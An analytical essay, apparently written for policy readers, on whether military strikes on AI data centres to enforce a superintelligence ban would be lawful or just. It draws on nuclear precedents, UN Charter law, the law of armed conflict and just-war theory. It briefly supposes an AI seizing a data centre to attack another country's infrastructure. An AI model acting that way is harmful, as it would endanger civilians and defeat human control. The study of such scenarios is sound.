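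In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again for failing to cooperate with weapons inspectors. Only one target seems to have been connected to nuclear weapons. The inspectors had left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. During that time, foreign governments had to rely largely on defectors and guesswork.

The United States led an invasion of Iraq in March 2003, claiming that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors had returned in November 2002 and had reported no sign that the nuclear programme had resumed. The Iraq Survey Group, which Washington sent to look for the weapons, confirmed in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and reported that it had no stockpiles of weapons. The invasion therefore did not delay any active programme. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians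 and about 4,500 American troops died in the war and the violence that followed.

An AI treaty would face a worse version of the same danger. Satellites can't show what a data centre is used for, and a government already afraid of extinction might take each refusal to answer questions as proof of a violation. In Iraq, Hans Blix and his inspectors could search buildings in person, and they still could not persuade the US government to wait before invading.

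### North Korea leaves the treaty

Governments neither bombed North Korea's nuclear programme nor secured lasting compliance. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but announced that it would leave after the IAEA found irregularities at its plants and asked for a special inspection. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the North Korean nuclear site at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". The American general Gary Luck described the risk, as Reiter records: "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south."

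The United States and North Korea made a deal instead, the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea stopped producing plutonium in return for fuel oil and the promise of two civilian reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested its first bomb in 2006. Sanctions followed but did not make it disarm.

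The eight-year freeze was long by the standards of the bombing campaigns, and nobody died for it, though supporters of strikes can fairly point out that North Korea still got the bomb. The NPT was also easy to leave, since members need only give three months' notice. The longer notice and exit checks in MIRI's draft would close the gap North Korea used, if the other parties were willing to risk the war that Luck described.

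### The strike on China that never came

By 1959 the United States knew Mao Zedong had started a nuclear programme. American intelligence warned in 1960 that China's "arrogant self-confidence" could lead it to miscalculate risks, and that a bomb would make this more dangerous. General Curtis LeMay thought war was coming and wanted it "sooner rather than later", according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017).

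President Kennedy and his advisers seriously considered bombing and covert paramilitary raids against China's nuclear programme, and his aides discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to documents described by the National Security Archive (2001). Fuhrmann adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons. The debate continued under President Johnson in 1964. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on one memo about a strike, and officials asked whether Moscow would help, but the Soviets weren't interested.

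A State Department study of October 1963 took a calmer view of China's aims. The study argued that a bomb would have "direct military value" for Beijing because other countries would be less likely to attack China. The Diplomat credits the study with preventing a nuclear war, but this may overstate its influence, since Kennedy probably never saw it. A memorandum published by the National Security Archive shows that, by 15 September 1964, Johnson's advisers had provisionally ruled out a pre-emptive strike. China tested its first bomb a month later.

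China has not used a nuclear weapon in the six decades since its first test in 1964, and President Nixon visited Beijing within eight years of that test. If LeMay had got his way, the United States would have fought a war to prevent a catastrophe that never happened. This is a strong reason not to trust confident predictions about what a rival will do with a new weapon.

The Chinese case is a stronger argument against governments that would attack because they fear a rival than against those who, like MIRI, expect the technology itself to kill everyone. The United States could risk being wrong about China because it could still deter China after the test. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, nobody would be left to deter it. But those who share MIRI's view still have to show that their forecast is better than the ones Kennedy received.

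### Iran after June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that morning. Over the following twelve days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iranian officials said more than a thousand people were killed in Iran, and Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel. Many of the dead on both sides were far from any nuclear site.

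The bombing clearly did great damage to Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but it is much less clear what happened to the uranium Iran already had. The IAEA had estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons need. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, as saying this could be enough for up to ten bombs. After the war Iran suspended cooperation, then let inspectors into some undamaged sites. The UN restored its sanctions that September.

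The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in early 2026. That June, the IAEA wrote that it could not give the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, or say whether Iran had stopped enriching, according to JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium*. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that by November Iran still hadn't admitted inspectors to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and that in the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Inspectors had planned to visit an enrichment plant on the day the bombing began. The IAEA does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

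Nobody outside Iran can therefore say how long a delay the strikes achieved. It could be many years if the uranium is buried under rubble and Iran has no hidden centrifuges, but far less if Iran moved the uranium in time. There is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb since, so claiming that the strikes failed also goes too far. But inspectors had regularly checked the uranium before the war, and by attacking, the attackers gave up much of their ability to find out how long the delay is.

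In a 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer proposed that the effect of such an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A country with very little may give up because rebuilding costs too much. One that has mastered making its own nuclear fuel, as Iran had, may decide that it needs a bomb to prevent another attack, and it has the knowledge to build one. A country halfway to that point could respond in either way. She offered this as a plausible hypothesis, and events in Iran have not yet confirmed or refuted it. If it holds for AI, the United States and China would be the worst targets, since both know how to rebuild everything they would lose.

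### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. Iran answered with missiles and drones against several Gulf states. On 1 March its drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other organisations, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed targeting Amazon's infrastructure, and that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

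The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply. One strike started a fire, and the authorities cut the electricity to a cluster of data centres. Amazon divides its computing in the Emirates into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the attack took two zones offline at once. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* gave an early count of about 60 Amazon services down in the region.

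The newsletter article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the attacks disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. Most of the people who noticed the disruption had no connection with the military side of the war. The article adds that the US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, though the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its work.

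Amazon at first expected restoration to take at least a day. It soon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. There is no confirmed casualty figure for the three sites or date for full recovery.

Iran's attacks showed that a few drones can disable a modern data centre, and that much of the harm falls on the operator's customers. They didn't test whether bombing would stop a training run, because Iran was retaliating in a war and nothing suggests that it hoped to slow AI research.

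### How far the comparison with AI goes

The table compares a large AI project with the nuclear programmes at Osirak and in Iran. The last column describes a typical case, but a single isolated training site would look more like Osirak.

| | Iraq, 1981 | Iran, 2025 | Large AI project in the United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites to destroy | One | Several, perhaps some unknown | Probably many |
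| What survives | Scientists and a little reactor fuel | Scientists and perhaps the enriched uranium | Researchers, methods and copies of models |
| Who can replace the equipment | France, which declined | Largely Iran itself | A few chip suppliers |
| Civilians who rely on the sites | Hardly any | Hardly any | Possibly banks, hospitals and many others |
| Nuclear weapons in the target state | None | None | Yes |

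States attacking AI sites would have some advantages over the air forces that searched for Iraq's secret plants in 1991. The largest sites are hard to hide, and the few companies that make advanced chips could refuse to replace those destroyed, much as France refused to rebuild Osirak. But refusing to supply chips would work far better against China than against the United States, whose companies design most of them. Suppliers can refuse to sell whether or not there has been an attack.

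A bigger difference is that AI models can be copied. Iran may have saved its uranium by moving it, but could not duplicate it. An AI company can keep copies of a model in several places, and engineers normally save a long training run at intervals so they can restart after a fault. If the latest copy is stored at another site, bombing the data centre would destroy the chips and perhaps a few hours of work. The company could then continue on whatever chips it had left or could rent. A strike would cause the longest delay if chips were scarce and no other available cluster were big enough to continue the run.

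Osirak also had no customers. A data centre used only for a secret training run might have none either, but commercial operators often use the same chips to train models and to serve the public. After the Gulf attacks, people could not rely on ordinary payments. An attack on a data centre that hospitals depended on could kill patients far away, so an attacker who counted only the staff inside would underestimate the deaths.

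The nuclear record has the least evidence about the most dangerous AI case, a strike on a nuclear-armed state. Fuhrmann notes that some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and that Moscow considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, when China already had the bomb. Neither attack happened. Iraq did fire Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, although Israel had nuclear weapons, and Israel did not retaliate. This is some evidence that a nuclear power will not necessarily answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. But the missiles landed nowhere near the reactor, and Washington was pressing Israel to stay out of the war. A government that had just lost its most important AI project to a rival's attack might have nobody urging it to hold back.

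## Would a strike on a data centre be lawful?

Twelve days after Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, the UN Security Council condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations". All fifteen members voted for Resolution 487, including the United States. The Council recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and considered the country entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions on Israel. No court has ruled on a strike against an AI project, so this vote is among the best guides to how governments would judge such a strike.

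### What the Charter forbids

Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, and Article 2(4) of its Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American legal scholars, set out three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, in a discussion of how the United States might lawfully sabotage China's AI development. A state may use force in another country with that country's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation under Chapter VII of the Charter, or in self-defence against an armed attack under Article 51.

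Enforcing a treaty isn't one of the exceptions, so calling a strike "enforcement" doesn't make it lawful. The United States similarly described its 2025 strikes on boats in the Caribbean as law enforcement, before it raided Caracas in January 2026 and captured President Maduro. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* calls presenting an obvious use of armed force as police work "legally incorrect". Supporters of an AI ban who compare enforcing it to domestic policing would face the same objection.

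Not all sabotage counts as force, however. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that an operation's "scale and effects" decide whether it is an armed attack. According to the International Law Blog (2026), Australia, Estonia, France and the United States judge cyber operations mainly by their consequences. But in *Reinterpreting the Legality of Forcible Self-Defence in Response to Non-Kinetic Cyber Attacks*, Hines finds no consensus on how the Charter applies to cyberattacks, especially those that do no physical damage.

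This uncertainty matters for MAIM because *Superintelligence Strategy* describes sabotage ranging from insiders tampering with training data to open cyberattacks on nearby power plants. Corn and Jensen think poisoning a rival's data would probably not amount to force. Wrecking a power plant with a cyberattack is much closer to bombing it. They add that many people regard Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's enrichment plant, as a use of force, although no government has officially taken that position.

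Quieter sabotage can still break the rule against intervention, which forbids states from coercing each other over matters that each may decide for itself. Corn and Jensen believe that carefully designed operations might avoid breaking this rule too. That would be harder for a government that followed the MAIM proposal and announced its threats in advance, because the announcement would be good evidence that it intended to coerce.

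### How close must the danger be?

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, a state must wait until the attack has begun. But many governments and lawyers hold that the Charter preserved an older right to act against an attack that is about to happen. They usually take their test for this from the Caroline affair, a 19th-century dispute over the destruction of a steamboat.

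In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American vessel that was supplying Canadian rebels. At least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain also had to show that its men had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

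A strike on a data centre would rarely meet Webster's test. A data centre takes many months to build, and training a dangerous model there could take months more, so governments would have ample time to deliberate.

Governments have tried to loosen the test. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that imminence had to be adapted to terrorists and hostile states with hidden weapons. Two years later, a panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan accepted self-defence against an imminent attack but not against a more distant one. The panel said that a state with good evidence of a distant threat should take it to the Security Council.

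Resolution 487 fits the panel's view, since Israel had claimed self-defence against a bomb that Iraq might build years later. The United States voted for the resolution, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained that her government judged the raid unlawful solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On her reasoning, a coalition that first tried inspections and sanctions might have a legal case for a strike. Other governments objected to the preventive attack itself, so trying sanctions first would not meet their objection.

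The attack on Iran in February 2026 drew the same objection. Legal experts argued in a statement carried by The Wire that the Security Council had not authorised the strikes, that Iran had attacked neither Israel nor the United States, and that there was no evidence of an imminent threat. Powerful states do break this rule, but they tend to claim that the threat was imminent. The ICJ reasoned in the Nicaragua case that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception to it.

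### Bombing a member of the treaty

Consent is the best legal ground for striking a state that has joined a ban. States have previously agreed in advance to outside intervention. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to "take action" to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force.

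The difficulty arises if the government withdraws its consent before a strike. Suppose a member hides a cluster, refuses inspection and tells the other members to keep their aircraft out. One can argue that its earlier promise still binds it, since the promise would mean little if the state could drop it whenever it became inconvenient. But most lawyers regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, a rule that states can't override by agreement. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, any treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void. On that view, a state can permit a particular operation on its soil but can't give up its protection from attack by treaty.

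No court has settled whether a strike on a data centre would be lawful. Permission limited to sites where inspectors have certified a violation would probably stand a better chance of being upheld than a general permission. MIRI's draft is closer to a general permission, because any member may act on evidence it finds credible. Members promise in Article XII not to treat a strike as aggression, but the article does not plainly state that each member consents to force on its own territory. Negotiators who wanted to rely on consent would need to add that statement.

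A state's breach of an AI treaty would not justify bombing it without its consent. The injured members could take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement. These are acts that would normally be unlawful but are allowed in response to another state's breach. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often follow, exclude the threat or use of force from countermeasures.

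### Bombing an outsider

*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 essay by Future of Citizenship, examines how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. Its title plays on the maxim that agreements must be kept, which binds only the parties to an agreement. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent, so an outsider that trains a forbidden model has broken no treaty. A ban could bind outsiders if it became customary law, which requires states to follow it generally and to believe they are legally obliged to do so. Even then, a state that had objected throughout could claim an exemption.

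Members could lawfully refuse to sell chips to the outsider, unless they had promised to trade with it. They could lawfully take countermeasures only if the outsider had committed a wrongful act. That act might be a failure of due diligence, the duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used to harm other states. The Dutch research centre HCSS (2025) lists due diligence among the basic obligations that apply when states develop military AI. Corn and Jensen considered a different rule, the ban on intervention, and conclude that most AI research does not breach it and so gives a rival no ground for countermeasures. A due diligence claim looks more promising, but the accused government could cite experts who think the danger is small.

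If members bombed the site anyway, the outsider would have suffered an armed attack. Article 51 would then entitle it to defend itself and to ask its allies for help, even though its data centre was of a kind the treaty forbids.

A private company might own the site without its government's support. Some states claim a right to use force against armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, describes this doctrine as controversial, and it applies only after the group has carried out an armed attack. A company training a model hasn't attacked anyone. If an AI had seized the data centre and was using it to bring down another country's dams, the case for self-defence would be much stronger, because an attack would already be under way.

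### Bombing a permanent member of the Council

Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto any Chapter VII resolution. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on the use of force. China or the United States could therefore block authorisation of a strike on its own territory if it broke a ban, or on an ally's territory if the ally did.

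The veto also protects an attacker that is a permanent member. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre without legal grounds, it could veto a Security Council resolution condemning the strike. The General Assembly could still condemn it, as no state has a veto there, but the Assembly can only recommend action. Because a permanent member can also veto authorisation of a strike on itself, the only possible legal grounds for attacking one are its own earlier consent and self-defence. A state relying on either would be in a dispute with a nuclear power, since all five permanent members have nuclear weapons.

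### Warnings and signatures under pressure

Article 2(4) covers threats as well as attacks. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ advised that a threat to use force is unlawful if the use itself would be. *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* (Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, 2021) likewise treats the threat and the use of nuclear force under one prohibition. A government may warn that it will defend itself if attacked, because self-defence is lawful. But Yudkowsky's imagined ultimatum to North Korea would be unlawful for the same reasons as the airstrike, even if North Korea complied and no force was used.

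A clear warning doesn't make an unlawful strike lawful, and issuing it is a separate breach of the law. This is awkward for supporters of a ban, who believe the warning makes force predictable and avoidable.

Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is also void if a state signed it because of a threat or use of force that violated the UN Charter. If a coalition threatened to bomb a small country's data centres unless it joined, neither the country's signature nor its consent to later strikes would be valid. Economic pressure would not void the treaty in this way. The diplomats who negotiated the convention condemned economic coercion in a separate declaration but left it out of Article 52, so a country that joined mainly to buy chips would still be bound.

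A state is still bound by terms it accepted under pressure that the UN Security Council authorised. Iraq could not escape the inspections of the 1990s by arguing that it had accepted them under threat, because the Council had authorised the war that defeated it.

### Is building a superintelligence an attack?

MIRI's drafters say at the start of the If Anyone Builds It draft that they are "not well-versed in international law". Its enforcement article still rests on the legal claim that self-defence under Article 51 "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the threat. One can make a better argument for this claim than the draft does.

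The argument starts from the purpose of the imminence requirement. A state must normally wait until an attack is imminent because waiting leaves time for a peaceful solution and the state can still defend itself when the attack comes. If nobody could resist a superintelligence once it existed, the last opportunity for defence would come before the system was finished. Daniel Bethlehem, formerly the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, proposed in 2012 that imminence should depend partly on the likely scale of an attack and on whether a state would get another chance to prevent it. Both factors would favour early action more strongly against a superintelligence than against the terrorists he was writing about.

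ICJ rulings partly support the argument. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. In its 1996 opinion, it could not decide whether a state whose survival was at stake might lawfully use even nuclear weapons. Because the court judges an armed attack by its scale and effects, one could argue that the builder's good intentions make no difference. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out "the destruction of humanity", which would be an attack of the largest possible scale.

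Under most readings of present law, a strike on a data centre would be unlawful, chiefly because training a model isn't yet an attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that supplying weapons to rebels did not amount to an armed attack, and that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. Building a dangerous AI system at home is further from an attack than arming a neighbour's rebels. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were considering ordinary AI development, and a project openly aimed at superintelligence would be a harder case, though it still wouldn't be an attack.

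Intention also matters more than the scale-and-effects test suggests. In a 2003 case about Iranian oil platforms, the ICJ asked whether mines and a missile had been aimed specifically at the United States. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, examines intention and causation where AI-enabled systems use force that nobody intended. A superintelligence that escaped its makers would raise both problems on a far larger scale. Self-defence is easier to argue if a government means to use its superintelligence as a weapon, the danger that Carayannis and Draper call "ASI-enabled warfare". Even then, a state claiming self-defence would need evidence of a coming attack as well as of the government's ambition.

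The Danube case offers limited support for a strike. The court was discussing necessity, an excuse for breaking an obligation in an emergency, and it rejected Hungary's plea because the peril was too uncertain. The prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone is also uncertain. The International Law Commission also says that necessity can't excuse breaching a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression.

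The argument would also justify too much. If building a superintelligence is an armed attack on everyone, every state that believes this could lawfully bomb the companies now trying to build one, and most of the leading ones are American. North Korea could claim that right as easily as Britain. Few of the governments that might lead a coalition would accept a reading of Article 51 that permits strikes on American companies.

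The claim that such a project is a threat to the peace is much stronger. Article 39 of the Charter leaves that judgement to the Security Council and doesn't require an attack. The Council has applied the phrase to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and, in 2014, to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. A race to build something that might kill everyone would easily belong with these. The Council could then order inspections, impose sanctions and, if these failed, authorise a strike. This route doesn't require stretching the meaning of self-defence, but any of the five permanent members could veto it.

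Lubin (2025) argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that the law on force covers starting and fighting wars but neglects the military preparations that shape them. A ban on superintelligence would fill part of that gap by restricting what states may build in peacetime.

### Is a data centre a military objective?

A separate body of law governs how states fight, and it applies from the first strike, even if the states were not already at war. Whether a target is lawful under these rules does not depend on whether the attacking state had the right to use force. The preamble to the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* states that nothing in these rules legitimises aggression.

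The attacker has to establish that the data centre is a military objective. Under the customary definition, an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this definition to the strikes in the Gulf. A site that stores military intelligence or runs AI for the armed forces would easily qualify, and so would one that was almost certain to be used for either purpose. A site doesn't qualify just because its owner has a contract with the army, or because it once trained a model that soldiers now use.

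These rules fit MAIM better than they fit MIRI's ban. If a government is training a superintelligence to disarm its rivals, the data centre has a military purpose. A company training one in the hope of curing cancer has no such purpose, so its data centre could be a civilian object even if the AI might accidentally kill everyone. The definition protects objects that don't help an enemy to fight, and it wasn't written with objects that could kill both sides in mind.

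The prevailing view, also found in the US Defense Department's manual, is that commanders must presume an object is civilian unless their information shows otherwise. Iranian state television claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had struck the Amazon sites to identify the sites' role in supporting the enemy. As Just Security points out, an attacker has to know that role before it fires. A coalition therefore couldn't lawfully bomb a data centre just because its owner refused to explain what the chips were doing.

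Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. Lawfare notes that cloud companies may separate military and civilian data in software but keep both on the same physical equipment. If a building qualifies as a military objective, the whole building counts as one, although lawyers disagree about how to count the civilian part.

### Counting the patients and the bank customers

An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not count damage to civilian servers inside a building that is itself a lawful target. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count that damage and take feasible steps to avoid it. Under the Red Cross view, an attacker might have to use a cyber operation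 against the military servers instead of a bomb if it would work as well.

Both views require an attacker to consider foreseeable harm to people outside the building. If a hospital depends on the site and patients would die when its systems failed, the attacker must count those deaths. According to Just Security, inconvenience doesn't count, so the attacker could disregard Gulf residents' loss of access to their bank accounts unless they went hungry or suffered some other physical harm. Lawyers haven't settled whether the loss of a computer system's functions counts if it has no physical effects.

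An attacker may have trouble foreseeing any of this, because cloud companies seldom reveal which services run in which building. Backup copies make a strike even harder to justify, because destroying one site then brings a smaller advantage, and the law permits less civilian harm in return.

A supporter of a ban would want to weigh the harm to civilians against the eight billion lives a strike might save, but the legal test doesn't obviously allow this. Military advantage means hindering the enemy's operations or helping one's own, and preventing an accident that would kill both populations does neither. A court shown real evidence of an extinction risk might well find a way around the wording, but a government can't assume that the size of the danger excuses whatever harm it does to civilians.

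The engineers inside a data centre are civilians, and an attacker may not target them unless they take a direct part in hostilities. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), leaves open whether running a data centre that serves both soldiers and civilians could ever count as direct participation. An engineer working on a purely civilian training run has a strong claim to protection, even if she is knowingly breaking an international ban.

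Erasing a model's weights by cyberattack might avoid these problems, since it need not hurt anyone. But governments disagree about whether data count as an object, as UNIDIR (2026) documents. If data don't count, the rules that protect civilian objects may not cover the weights.

### How much could a treaty change?

Members could consent to a strike explicitly in the treaty, and make that consent depend on a finding by inspectors. They could also define forbidden projects precisely enough that a breach would clearly justify countermeasures. If nearly every country joined, their agreement would be evidence of how states now understand self-defence, although a treaty among a few countries can't reinterpret the UN Charter for all 193 members. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI, and these steps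 would be a practical start.

Members would need the Security Council to bind states outside the treaty. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council required every state to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from getting weapons of mass destruction, whether or not the state had signed the relevant treaties. A similar resolution could extend a limit on training compute to the whole world. It could provide for inspections and sanctions straight away, and leave any authorisation of force to a later vote.

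A treaty could also make lawful strikes less harmful. Scher and colleagues propose that members avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, to make monitoring easier. Fewer hospitals and banks would then depend on a building that might be bombed. Their draft doesn't require sites to be far from cities, because many are already near cities and the group expects that a data centre could be shut down without much collateral damage. They mention that another agreement might treat AI data centres as military facilities. That would determine how members regard the buildings, but it would not make the staff soldiers or remove the duty to spare them.

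Members can't use a treaty to exempt themselves from the UN Charter, because under Article 103 their obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty. They can't remove the veto without amending the Charter, and every permanent member would have to ratify the amendment. The permanent members could promise not to use the veto when inspectors report a forbidden training run, but if one of them broke that promise, its veto would still count.

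A government that expected extinction within weeks would probably strike even if doing so were illegal. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the UN Security Council's permission, to stop attacks on civilians in Kosovo, and an independent international commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". The commission could cite massacres and mass expulsions, but a government that bombed a data centre would have only its prediction. If the strike worked, nobody could check whether that prediction had been right.

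## Who may be killed to prevent a danger that has not yet arrived?

A strike can break the law and still be right, as the Kosovo commission judged NATO's campaign to be. But anyone who defends such a strike must justify killing particular people. Suppose a coalition bombs a data centre where engineers are training a forbidden model. The dead might include the minister who ordered the project, an engineer who runs the training, an armed guard, a cleaner, a neighbour whose house catches fire, and a patient in another city whose hospital keeps its records on the servers. None of them has attacked anyone, and the disaster the coalition fears may never come.

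### Walzer's "sufficient threat"

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer proposed the best-known moral test for striking first. He thought it was too strict to require that an attack be imminent, and instead allowed a first strike against a "sufficient threat". The other side must plainly intend harm, its active preparations must make that intention dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He thought Israel met this test in June 1967.

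A project to build superintelligence could meet the second and third conditions. It would usually fail the first, hostile intention, because its builders may want to cure diseases or get rich. A supporter of a ban could drop that condition, since people would die whether or not anyone meant to kill them. But hostile intention also helps a government tell which of its many well-armed neighbours is dangerous. Without it, the government needs some other reliable sign, and nobody has a tested theory for predicting which training run would be fatal.

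Walzer rejected preventive war, which fails his test for when a state may strike first. Governments justify such a war as a way to avoid a worse one later, but he thought nobody could make that comparison. He also thought this reasoning treats war as ordinary politics and ignores how much changes once states start killing people.

### A permission that rivals can use too

In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban, a philosopher and law professor at Georgetown University, judges a rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. A general permission to attack states that might become dangerous does badly on this test. It would permit many more wars, including a first strike by India on Pakistan or by Pakistan on India. These wars would also depend on guesses about distant threats. Reasonable people disagree about such threats, and fear makes people judge them badly.

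Permitting attacks on suspicion would create some of the danger it was meant to remove, because each of two rivals would have a new reason to fear the other and to strike first. The strategist Thomas Schelling described this problem during the Cold War. Henry Shue, another scholar of the ethics of war, replied to Luban's defence of a limited right to prevention and thinks the problem is more serious than Luban allows. Dishonest governments could also exaggerate threats, but Luban puts less weight on this because his other objections apply even when everyone is sincere.

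Luban's limited right lets a state strike first at a "rogue state", meaning one with a militaristic policy, an ideology that favours violence, a record of using violence, and a growing capacity for it. Only the threatened state may strike, not a third party acting on its behalf. If superintelligence would kill everyone, that limit excludes no state, because every state is a potential victim.

A much more important limit is that the seriousness of the threat must come from what the target state intends. Otherwise, Luban points out, a country that knowingly released large amounts of greenhouse gas would become a legitimate target. An accidental superintelligence is more like those emissions than like an invasion. So his exception might permit a strike on a dictator who wanted a superintelligence to conquer his neighbours, but it would not permit one on a company that hoped to cure cancer.

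Supporters of a ban can reply that every country emits greenhouse gases, while only a few sites could train a dangerous model, so an exception for those sites alone would permit far fewer wars. This is a good reply if states define the exception narrowly and in advance. If a government invents the exception during a crisis, to use against a rival it already fears, it gives other states the general permission that Luban warned about.

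Luban also answers a common argument about long-term risks, which treats an attack as almost imminent if it is very likely to happen eventually. If an enemy has a 10% chance of attacking in any given year, the chance of at least one attack in N years is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which reaches 80% after a little over 15 years. But a yearly risk of 10% suggests that the enemy has no present plan to attack, and the high total mostly reflects what might change over those 15 years.

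People who fear AI can do the same calculation with their own yearly estimate and conclude that disaster is nearly certain within a generation. Most of that risk would come from projects that nobody has started. The long-term risk is an excellent reason to begin negotiating, but it doesn't show that the data centre now targeted for bombing is the dangerous one.

### Dangerous people and liable people

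A rule that causes very few wars could still permit the killing of people who have done nothing to lose their protection from attack. The philosopher Jeff McMahan begins *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) by noting that all defence is against future harm, since nobody can defend against harm already done. An attack in progress is strong evidence that more harm is coming, but other evidence can sometimes be stronger.

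McMahan imagines a patient who will be completely paralysed for a time, starting in about a week. An old enemy says he will kill the patient then, and the enemy's diary contains the full plan. The police think the patient is deluded, and only one hospital can keep him alive. McMahan thinks the patient may kill the enemy now if nothing else would work, because the enemy has made himself liable by planning a murder, even though the attack is days away.

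McMahan contrasts this enemy with a five-year-old boy whose genes give him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. Society might be justified in keeping the boy away from other people for life. But isolating him would wrong him, because he has committed no crime, and society would owe him as normal and happy a life as it could provide. The boy may be more dangerous than the enemy, but danger alone doesn't make him liable.

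Killing someone who isn't liable requires a much stronger justification, which McMahan calls necessity. In a later essay, *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, he explains that a victim may kill several liable attackers to save one life. But if bystanders would be killed as a side effect, the killing must save more people than it kills, and if the killer intends their deaths as a means, it must save far more. Even then, the killing wrongs them. The harm that prevention averts is also speculative and must be discounted, while the deaths that a preventive war causes are nearly certain. McMahan concludes that only "near-apocalyptic" harms could be large enough to justify killing bystanders. Human extinction obviously is, so the justification depends almost entirely on how likely extinction is and whether the strike would prevent it.

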